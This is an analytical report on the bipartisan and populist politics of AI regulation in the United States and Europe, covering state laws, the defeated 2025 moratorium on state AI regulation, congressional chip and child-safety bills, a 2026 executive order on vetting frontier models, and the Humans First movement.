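Jacobson and her colleagues also studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022 to find out why only some divided the parties. They identify four things that can trigger partisan conflict: how a bill's supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the bill falls into. Supporters can influence all four, as a bill in Idaho shows.

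In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative in Idaho, proposed rules for the software that courts use to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. His supporters first said the software could be racially biased. Another legislator denied that it was. A spokesman for the state's criminal defense lawyers said the existing system of cash bail was unfair to poor defendants, and that bias in algorithms was only "a theoretical potential problem". Legislators seemed about to repeat a familiar argument about race and criminal justice.

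Chaney and his allies then redefined the problem, saying that nobody outside the company could see how much weight the software gave each factor. They therefore dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept one that opened its documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The bill's most active outside supporter was a business group, the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. These companies lose customers when courts release defendants without bail, so they wanted limits on software that helps courts do so. Their support let Republicans vote for regulation without voting against business. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union also told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. This example moved the debate from crime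 toward the government's use of software on its citizens. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and of the people they hired, even though it contained no penalties. In Colorado, a 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurance associations and civil rights groups had testified on opposite sides. A year later, some Colorado Republicans supported stricter rules on facial recognition. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor of those rules, and only two industry witnesses testified against them.

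Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases can't show how often party conflict stops an AI bill. They also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may vote for a notice requirement because it costs companies little, while a Democrat votes for it as a first step toward something stronger, and they will disagree about the next bill. The researchers expected cooperation to become harder as AI developers learned to lobby in every state. But their four triggers still help explain which bills have made progress in Congress.

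### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI to Trump's budget legislation, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that they did it so quietly that serious opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. Greene, who had voted for it, said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because it violated states' rights. The bill had passed in May by 215 votes to 214, so a no vote from her could have defeated it.

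Republicans who held state office then opposed the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. They praised the bill and Trump's aim of American AI dominance, but said they could not support a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton wrote an open letter against the moratorium from Texas, where the legislature had just passed AI rules to protect children. But she told Woolf that she still wanted Texas to regulate AI companies lightly.

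Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 of the 100 seats. Hawley was among the first to demand the removal of the moratorium, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also rebelled. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

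At about one in the morning on July 1, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. It passed 99 to 1. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that works with both parties, told Woolf that by then everyone had "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

### What a 99–1 vote proves

Beall's account makes the margin much weaker evidence that senators opposed the moratorium. Once senators knew it would fail, those who liked it had little reason to vote to keep it and give an opponent material for an advertisement. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against the amendment.

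A more realistic measure is how many Republicans had to defect. If all 47 Democrats and their allies wanted the moratorium removed, four Republicans were enough to make a majority of 51, and Hawley, Paul and Johnson were three of them. This would explain why Cruz worked so hard for Blackburn's support and why he was defeated so heavily once he lost it. Many more Republicans may have opposed the moratorium without saying so, but the vote can't show whether there were four opponents or 52.

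In November 2025, less than five months later, the administration and technology lobbyists tried to put the moratorium into the annual defense bill, according to a column in UnHerd (2025). The attempt suggests that well under 52 Republican senators were firmly against it. The column listed Hawley, Paul, and Governors Sanders and DeSantis among the opponents, along with Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Greene again argued for federalism, defending the right of states to make their own laws "on AI and anything else". Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, focused on corporate power, telling Semafor that the AI industry controlled the White House. Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill.

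### Preemption without Congress

Trump's order of December 2025 sent the Justice Department to court against state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission had the power to cancel state law.

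Even without that power, the administration may be able to discourage states from acting. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, which the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This Democratic state weakened its law without any action by Congress, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

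Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked for Google, wrote a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a state Senate primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. His win shows that a Republican can win a primary after the White House opposes his AI bill, but not that AI safety wins Republican primaries, since voters had many possible reasons for choosing him.

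Connecticut went ahead with regulation despite federal pressure. Its Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade association had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Members of Congress who voted to preserve state laws therefore did protect something that supporters of regulation value. But their votes protected states only from a federal statute, and a governor still had to be willing to face a lawsuit.

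### Children, electricity and chips

Bills to protect children drew the most lopsided votes in 2026. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act, introduced by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would ban companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support, for people under 18. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the vote. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), senators first narrowed the bill's age-check requirement from AI in general to companion chatbots. Cruz voted for the bill but said it needed more revision. He had just introduced a rival bill that relied on accounts managed by parents. In June, the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's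 *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The House and Senate agreed on the goal of protecting children online but not on how to do it. In June, the House overwhelmingly approved a package of online safety measures (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill mostly about social media (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). This dispute was between the two chambers, not simply between the parties, and such disputes can also stop a bill from passing.

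Both chambers have held floor votes on data center bills. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider charging large data centers for the extra electricity costs they cause (Mondaq's *Midterms & Tech Policy*). The act is easy to support because it only requires regulators to "consider" new standards. On November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a bill sponsored by Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others. That bill would speed up federal permits and protect households from the cost of supplying data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It could therefore appeal both to senators who want more construction and to those who want lower electricity bills.

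Three bills on advanced chips are closest to becoming law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling their most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the government require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would have American officials first negotiate with allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then impose the controls on foreign companies. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put all three into the final defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

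A similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, had failed a year earlier. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the bill, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before China could. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress took it out of the defense bill. In 2026 the White House did not endorse the three new bills, but it gave lawmakers technical advice and added provisions to one of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By November, Democrats had also won the elections, and Nvidia faced a scandal over reports that US officials suspected a woman close to its chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. It is impossible to say which change mattered most, but the sponsors cited the scandal directly.

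### Rules for the most advanced models

Two House members tried to write safety rules for the most advanced models that offered something to both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required safety measures from the largest developers and, in return, barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year ban on state regulation.

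The draft also faced a problem unrelated to party, because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that those on research and technology cleared the Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and require them to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

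In September, while AI executives were calling for a slowdown, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

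On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that changed the bargain by letting states keep laws stricter than the federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to this by December 1 and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new outline also adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

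The table lists the main AI bills that had sponsors from both parties and were still pending in early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors include | Furthest stage reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Accepted for the final defense bill | Eastland |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (R), Bill Foster (D) | Accepted for the final defense bill | Eastland |
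| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (R), with Democrats | Accepted for the final defense bill | Eastland |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Members of both parties | Passed the House | Mondaq |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Shelley Moore Capito (R) and others | Senate voted 73–25 to take it up | Crowell & Moring |
| GUARD Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Cleared Senate committee 22–0 | Newsmax |
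| Bills from the Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Some cleared House committee | Saxena |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it | Lau and colleagues |
| SAFE KIDS Act | John Curtis (R), Adam Schiff (D) | Introduced | Ripon Advance |

### Whether the coalition can enact a law

A coalition in Congress has twice blocked federal preemption of state AI laws, even though the president wanted it.

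Lawmakers have also shown they can pass a law on a narrow subject. The Take It Down Act of 2025 targets sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Both parties supported it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it. The chip bills could soon pass too. In both cases, the White House helped or at least did not fight hard, and lawmakers did not have to decide whether state AI laws would survive.

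The four triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified fit this record quite well. Supporters of the chip bills define the problem as China, and supporters of the GUARD Act define it as harm to children, so Republicans can vote for both without giving up an older position. But the FRONTIER Act raises the question of who regulates, on which the parties do have older positions. This explanation is made in hindsight, since nobody used the triggers beforehand to predict which bills would advance.

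By Lau and colleagues' December 1 count, Democrats will have 56 senators, one more than WilmerHale counted. They will therefore need four Republicans instead of five to bring most bills to a vote, and Hawley might be one. Trahan can probably get a bill through the House without Obernolte, so losing him would matter mainly in the Senate, where a Republican co-author could reassure the few Republicans she needs. But a bill that overrides strict state laws would lose Democratic votes. Some incoming Democratic chairs are also resisting a special committee on AI because it would take work from their committees.

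The two sides may be closer on preemption than their slogans suggest. At a panel on December 1, Fiefia said that three years was "a lifetime in AI" and that states should keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he was content for the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, said that companies wanted consistent rules, not preemption "for its own sake" (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A strict federal law limited to catastrophic risks might satisfy all three. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write such bills. It has more than two dozen members but no formal power and no record yet.

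The AI legislation with the strongest cross-party support treats China as the opponent, which is awkward for anyone hoping for an agreement with Beijing. Members who vote to keep chips from China have not shown any willingness to accept limits on both countries. The Chip Security Act might still be useful later, because a verified treaty would probably require governments to know where advanced chips are.

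### Parliamentarians in Britain and Europe

British politicians from several parties have gone further than the Americans who voted down the moratorium, by agreeing on rules to enact. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a campaign by the nonprofit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

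But signing a statement is much less risky for a politician than voting against a party leader, and the statement left the details of the rules open. Cross-party support is also less decisive in Britain, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass an AI law without opposition votes, or decline to introduce one even if many members of all parties want it. British campaigners therefore mainly have to persuade ministers, while American campaigners need senators from both parties.

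Evidence on how European populist parties vote on AI is scarce, and there appears to be no systematic study of their votes. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, but the total does not show how populists voted. Even a breakdown by party would be hard to interpret, since a nationalist could vote against the act because he disliked either regulation or the EU.

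In September 2025, Italy's governing coalition passed a national AI law that includes prison terms for harmful deepfakes and requires parents' consent before children under 14 use AI. Giorgia Meloni leads the coalition, and her party, Brothers of Italy, is nationalist and often classed as populist. So a populist right-wing party in power can favor AI regulation, at least when it concerns children and fraud. The law supplements European rules that already bound Italy, so it is weak evidence of whether such a party would accept a new commitment to a rival country.

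## Media figures and organisers who built support on the right and left

Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders are the best-known figures to have brought AI risk to populist audiences. The organizers behind them often rely on money or contacts from groups that already feared an AI catastrophe. Left and right attack the same companies and have signed some of the same documents. But Humans First, which tried to bring activists from both sides into one organization, abandoned that effort within two months of its launch. Most of the public's worry about AI is older than these people's campaigns, so they don't seem to have created it. Many of the protesters they now work with came only to stop a data center.

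### Bannon's campaign on *War Room*

Bannon attacks the AI companies on economic and religious grounds. He accuses them of "techno-feudalism", in which a few owners of the technology will make everyone else depend on them. His religious objection is to transhumanism. In a 2025 episode quoted by Salon, he named Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the "four horsemen" and said they wanted eternal life because they did not share the beliefs of the Judeo-Christian West. Joe Allen, who covered the subject for the show, told Salon that the horsemen were not meant literally, but that Bannon was much more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Safety tests won't satisfy listeners who accept this religious argument, because they object to the companies' aim itself.

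Allen, a former concert rigger, did much of the explaining of AI to Bannon's audience. According to Spitfire News, he discussed transhumanism on *War Room* for five years before he left to help start Humans First. Salon suggested that Bannon's attacks on AI might be just another part of his feud with Musk, whose company SpaceX he wanted Trump to nationalize. The feud may have made the attacks harsher, but Allen's segments began years before Musk allied himself with Trump in 2024.

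Bannon's demands became more specific over time. In 2025 he mostly wanted AI stopped, and he helped sink the compromise on the state-law moratorium by complaining to Marsha Blackburn's office. Futurism's *Friendly Fire* reported that he and the activist Laura Loomer criticized Trump that September for dining with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. In March 2026 Allen used *War Room* to promote a tour of town halls, and in May Bannon called for the government to test and approve the most powerful models. Bannon had promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017, but on this issue he seems to dislike the companies more than he dislikes federal agencies.

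### Other right-wing media

Other conservative commentators share Bannon's fears but not his remedy. In December 2025, a writer who has co-authored work with the broadcaster Glenn Beck said in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he agreed "completely" with Sanders that AI needed more public discussion. He described the same threats to jobs and privacy and the same unaccountable technology elite. But he argued for limited government and worried that Sanders wanted sweeping rules that would freeze innovation.

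Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, presented regulation as a fight against "Big AI billionaires" and "an avalanche of globalist money" in an opinion article for The Washington Times (Kremer, 2026). Her wording makes AI rules part of a struggle that MAGA voters already support. The word "globalist" could also make it harder to persuade those voters to accept a treaty, since nationalists usually call treaties globalist too.

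Some of the harshest attacks on Humans First have come from conservative outlets. In July 2026, Fox News Digital reported that left-wing activists were running some of the group's protests, and other conservative sites repeated the story. In *Fake MAGA?*, written for the Daily Wire, Berrien said that the group "poses as conservative". Republicans who read these outlets may first hear the movement described as a left-wing trick.

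Allen told Salon that conservatives ranged from Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster, who took the prospect of runaway machine intelligence "entirely too seriously", to people who didn't know or care about AI. He said many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims fell between the two and felt "enormous apprehension".

### Religious leaders

Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, took up the issue after hearing that a friend's attachment to an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. Mickle (2026) reports in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that Grayston held an hour-long discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards. He then spoke at other churches, wrote an article for a religious news site and helped draft educational materials for other faith leaders. He says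 he wants "common-sense regulation", not an end to AI.

Grayston's case shows how an advocacy group can reach people who would probably never attend a talk on AI policy. He already had a moral concern, the group gave him arguments, and he took them to congregations that trusted him. More than 30 pastors also lobbied Trump directly by signing the letter that Humans First sent him in May 2026, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026).

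Pope Leo XIV has a far larger audience than any of them. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly from Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. His message connects the pastors' concern for the soul with the unions' concern for work. Whether he can persuade populist voters is unknown. Evangelicals, a large part of Trump's base, don't recognize his authority, and although 60 percent of respondents in Toscano and Stone's survey agreed with his statement, they didn't know it was his.

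### Sanders and his allies

Sanders makes almost the same economic argument as Bannon, but without the theology. In November 2025 he questioned Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose work underlies modern AI, in front of students at Georgetown University. They discussed mass unemployment, AI companions and robot armies. Hinton thought robot armies would make war easier to start because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die. Sanders also said that AI could improve health care and education. He thought the real question was "who controls it and who benefits from it", according to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025).

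At first Sanders said little about what to do. In a CNN interview in December, he asked how people would feed their families if there were no jobs (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*) and said lawmakers should think seriously about a moratorium on new data centers (Inquisitr, *Bernie Sanders On AI*). By September 2026 he wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Like Bannon, he had moved from a general warning to specific demands, but his demands were very different from Bannon's.

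Unions and progressive groups joined him in opposing the companies. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. Participants did not know who else was coming, and the institute excluded the AI industry, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon, Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed as individuals.

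Endorsing a set of principles doesn't commit a group to supporting any particular bill. For example, a teachers' union and a conservative institute can both want companies held accountable but disagree about who should do it.

### How Humans First began

Humans First went further than the declaration by trying to organize ordinary people from both camps. The fullest history of the group is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and lobbying. That summer they began to discuss a popular movement. Many in the AI safety movement believe that AI will lead to collective ruin. Allen did not share that belief, but he thought their warnings could be the basis for a popular movement.

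Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in January 2026, and the center lent it start-up money. It launched publicly in March with two wings. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. Kremer, a Tea Party founder who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, led the right wing. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party veteran and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended her because she was good at getting people to rallies.

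The first town halls were in Florida, where the group supported an AI bill proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis. Kremer led activists to the office of the House speaker, who would not allow a vote on the bill. The group also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their investors.

At a meeting in a Manhattan church that month, one organizer came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump, and Allen sat at the back. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported nearly 75 people with a wide range of political views. Spitfire News reported more than 50, in an audience that seemed to lean liberal. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance. But the Florida bill the group was promoting required parents' permission for children's chatbot accounts, and critics said age checks could mean collecting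 everyone's identity documents. People on the left and right could easily agree that AI companies were dangerous and still disagree about the bill.

### Why the left and right wings separated

Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks shared an essay by Jordan Schachtel attacking Humans First and called the group "a censorship power play". Sacks's post drew more than 21 million views, and Musk repeated the criticism. Schachtel argued that the group was a front for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, many of whose followers fear AI. His main evidence was that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $10 million from a foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to Democrats.

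A month later, Humans First announced that it would become a purely conservative organization with Kremer as chair, and that its progressive staff would form their own group. Kremer explained the split in Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), saying that "the left and the right operate in completely different ways" and that even their vocabulary differed. She told Transformer that activists have to trust their leaders, and that her activists would not trust people who had wanted Harris to win.

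Transformer concluded that the attacks had also played a significant part. Critics such as Sacks had access to Trump, who tends to distrust groups friendly with Democrats. The two explanations fit together, because links to the left are a bigger liability when a presidential adviser publicizes them. The split did not satisfy the critics, and Schachtel presented it in his own publication, The Dossier, as an admission that the group had never been bipartisan or grassroots.

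Kremer has said that Humans First took no money from Moskovitz and was already independent when she joined. But she told Transformer in the summer that Humans First had not yet repaid the center's loan, and she would not say how large the loan was. Transformer disclosed in the article that its main funder is the Moskovitz foundation.

Humans First lost two of its leaders because of the separation. Allen left because he did not want to belong to a partisan group, and McCoy left while the progressive wing was still setting itself up. The remaining conservatives hired people whom Trump's supporters would find hard to call liberals, including two former advisers or spokespeople for his campaigns and a woman who had signed a false certificate stating that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

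### The letter of May 2026 and the order that followed

On May 18, 2026, more than 60 Trump allies sent him a letter asking him to make the government test and approve the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that Humans First organized the letter and that Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser signed it. Other signatories included Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies cannot use without official permission, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. They also praised Trump's leadership, so that he could accept the proposal without admitting a mistake.

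Trump was about to sign a voluntary scheme much weaker than what the letter asked for. He cancelled the signing ceremony three days after the letter, then signed a shorter version on June 2. The table compares the letter with the May draft, as described in Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), and with the final text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

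| | May letter | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government review | Before deployment | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Government approval needed for release | Yes | No | No |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, market manipulation | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. The 30 days run before a company shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order also states that its section on advanced models does not authorize compulsory licensing, which the letter had requested.

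### Whether the organizers influenced the order

Kremer claimed the order as a win, saying it was evidence that "you can promote American innovation without sacrificing American values", according to *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, Raw Story's summary of a Washington Post article. A source familiar with the administration later told Axios that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

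The timing weakens Kremer's claim. Plans for the order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The news alarmed officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). By the time of the letter, the press was already reporting that Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were pushing for safeguards (Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?*, 2026). The draft order was ready to sign three days after the letter.

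The text later moved further from what the letter's 60 signatories wanted, and phone calls to Trump seem to have had more effect than the letter. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks each called him the night before the ceremony or that morning, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Citing Axios, Tech Times adds that Sacks secured the shorter review and the ban on compulsory licensing.

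However, Trump still signed the order 12 days after those calls, when he could have dropped it. Fear of angering his base may have contributed, but so may Bessent, Wiles and the security agencies, and no published account shows how much each mattered. The anonymous source is not neutral, since the administration benefits if a critical group looks unimportant. An organization without access can still have influence if a president worries about the voters it claims to represent. Humans First's spokesman, Chris Barron, told Axios that in the end Trump would "understand what the base of his party wants". Raw Story reports that the White House revised an earlier AI order in 2025 after a backlash from the base. That suggests his supporters can sometimes change his decisions, but it happened before Humans First existed.

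### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in a Washington ballroom. Nearly 300 people attended, including clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The day before, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

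Sanders and Bannon both said a few rich men had too much power over AI and the federal government should restrain them. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie". Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). But Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and laboratories before turning to domestic rules.

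Their domestic positions may be closer than that suggests. Bannon had asked in May for government approval of powerful models, and Sanders planned a bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Neither man would let a company decide by itself to release such a system, so a strict licensing law could in principle attract both. But when they shared a platform in Washington, neither suggested such a law to the other, and the event produced no proposal that both could support.

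Humans First moved closer to Bannon's position in October, when it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Progressives would find it hard to campaign for the visa restrictions, so a group with both a left and a right wing could hardly have published this platform. This makes Kremer's explanation for the split more convincing.

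### Data centers as a way into the issue

Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, did not know what a data center was until officials approved one 300 yards from their home. It would use more than four million gallons of water a day, and they feared it would drain the local aquifers. The Snyders, who call themselves "hard-core Republicans" and support Trump, sued and started a campaign to unseat three county officials. Bart Snyder told Mickle he would now work with anyone who opposed data centers, whatever their party.

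People like the Snyders don't need an opinion on superintelligence, because the harm they expect is close by and a county board can stop it. In March 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observed that progressives and Trump voters were turning out together at such fights. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they thought the opposition was still local but might grow into a national movement that could divide the MAGA coalition.

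Humans First tried to bring that about with a national day of protest on July 18. It claimed 142 protests in 42 states, according to a Fox News post quoted in Instapundit's *Astroturf All the Way Down*. Fox News Digital examined footage from five of them and found few people there. It also found that a local branch of the Green Party had organized one near Chicago, as Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reported. Five protests picked by a critic can't establish turnout at the rest. The Green Party's role undermines the group's claim to be leading a conservative revolt, but it also confirms that opposition to data centers attracts people from both sides.

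Transformer's reporter visited a protest of more than 30 people in heavy rain and wildfire smoke in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Those interviewed seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name, though some progressives worried about the group's politics had emailed the organizer, Renee Spaziani. Spaziani learned that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said.

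This opposition has shown little sign so far of carrying over to advanced AI. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, opposition to local data centers rose sharply, but the share who said the government regulated AI too little did not clearly rise in either party. That share had less room to rise because many of those who turned against data centers already wanted more regulation, but a strong spillover would probably still have shown up.

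Local protesters and safety campaigners also want different things. A company could satisfy the Snyders by building elsewhere, while auditing its models would do nothing for their water. But advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, so a wide enough moratorium on data centers would slow its development regardless of why people voted for it. Local opposition may help campaigners more by slowing construction than by bringing them new supporters.

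### Whether media figures lead their audience

Polling suggests that Bannon found an audience that was already worried about AI. In Pew's yearly survey, Republican concern peaked in 2023, two years before his campaign became prominent, and then fell. It might have fallen further without *War Room*, but the figures don't show the rise one would expect if he were persuading large numbers of people.

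The organizers' own accounts also suggest that people were already concerned about AI. Allen told Transformer that the time for waking people up about AI had "long since passed", and that the task now was to correct false stories about it. Kremer says she became interested after hearing about data center protests in 2024, so she followed people who were already protesting.

Media figures can matter by telling people worried about AI what to ask for. Few voters would have thought on their own of requiring government approval for AI models, and Steve Bannon took that demand to an audience that usually distrusts federal agencies. Nobody has published a test of whether his listeners adopted it.

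### The case that this is a small circle

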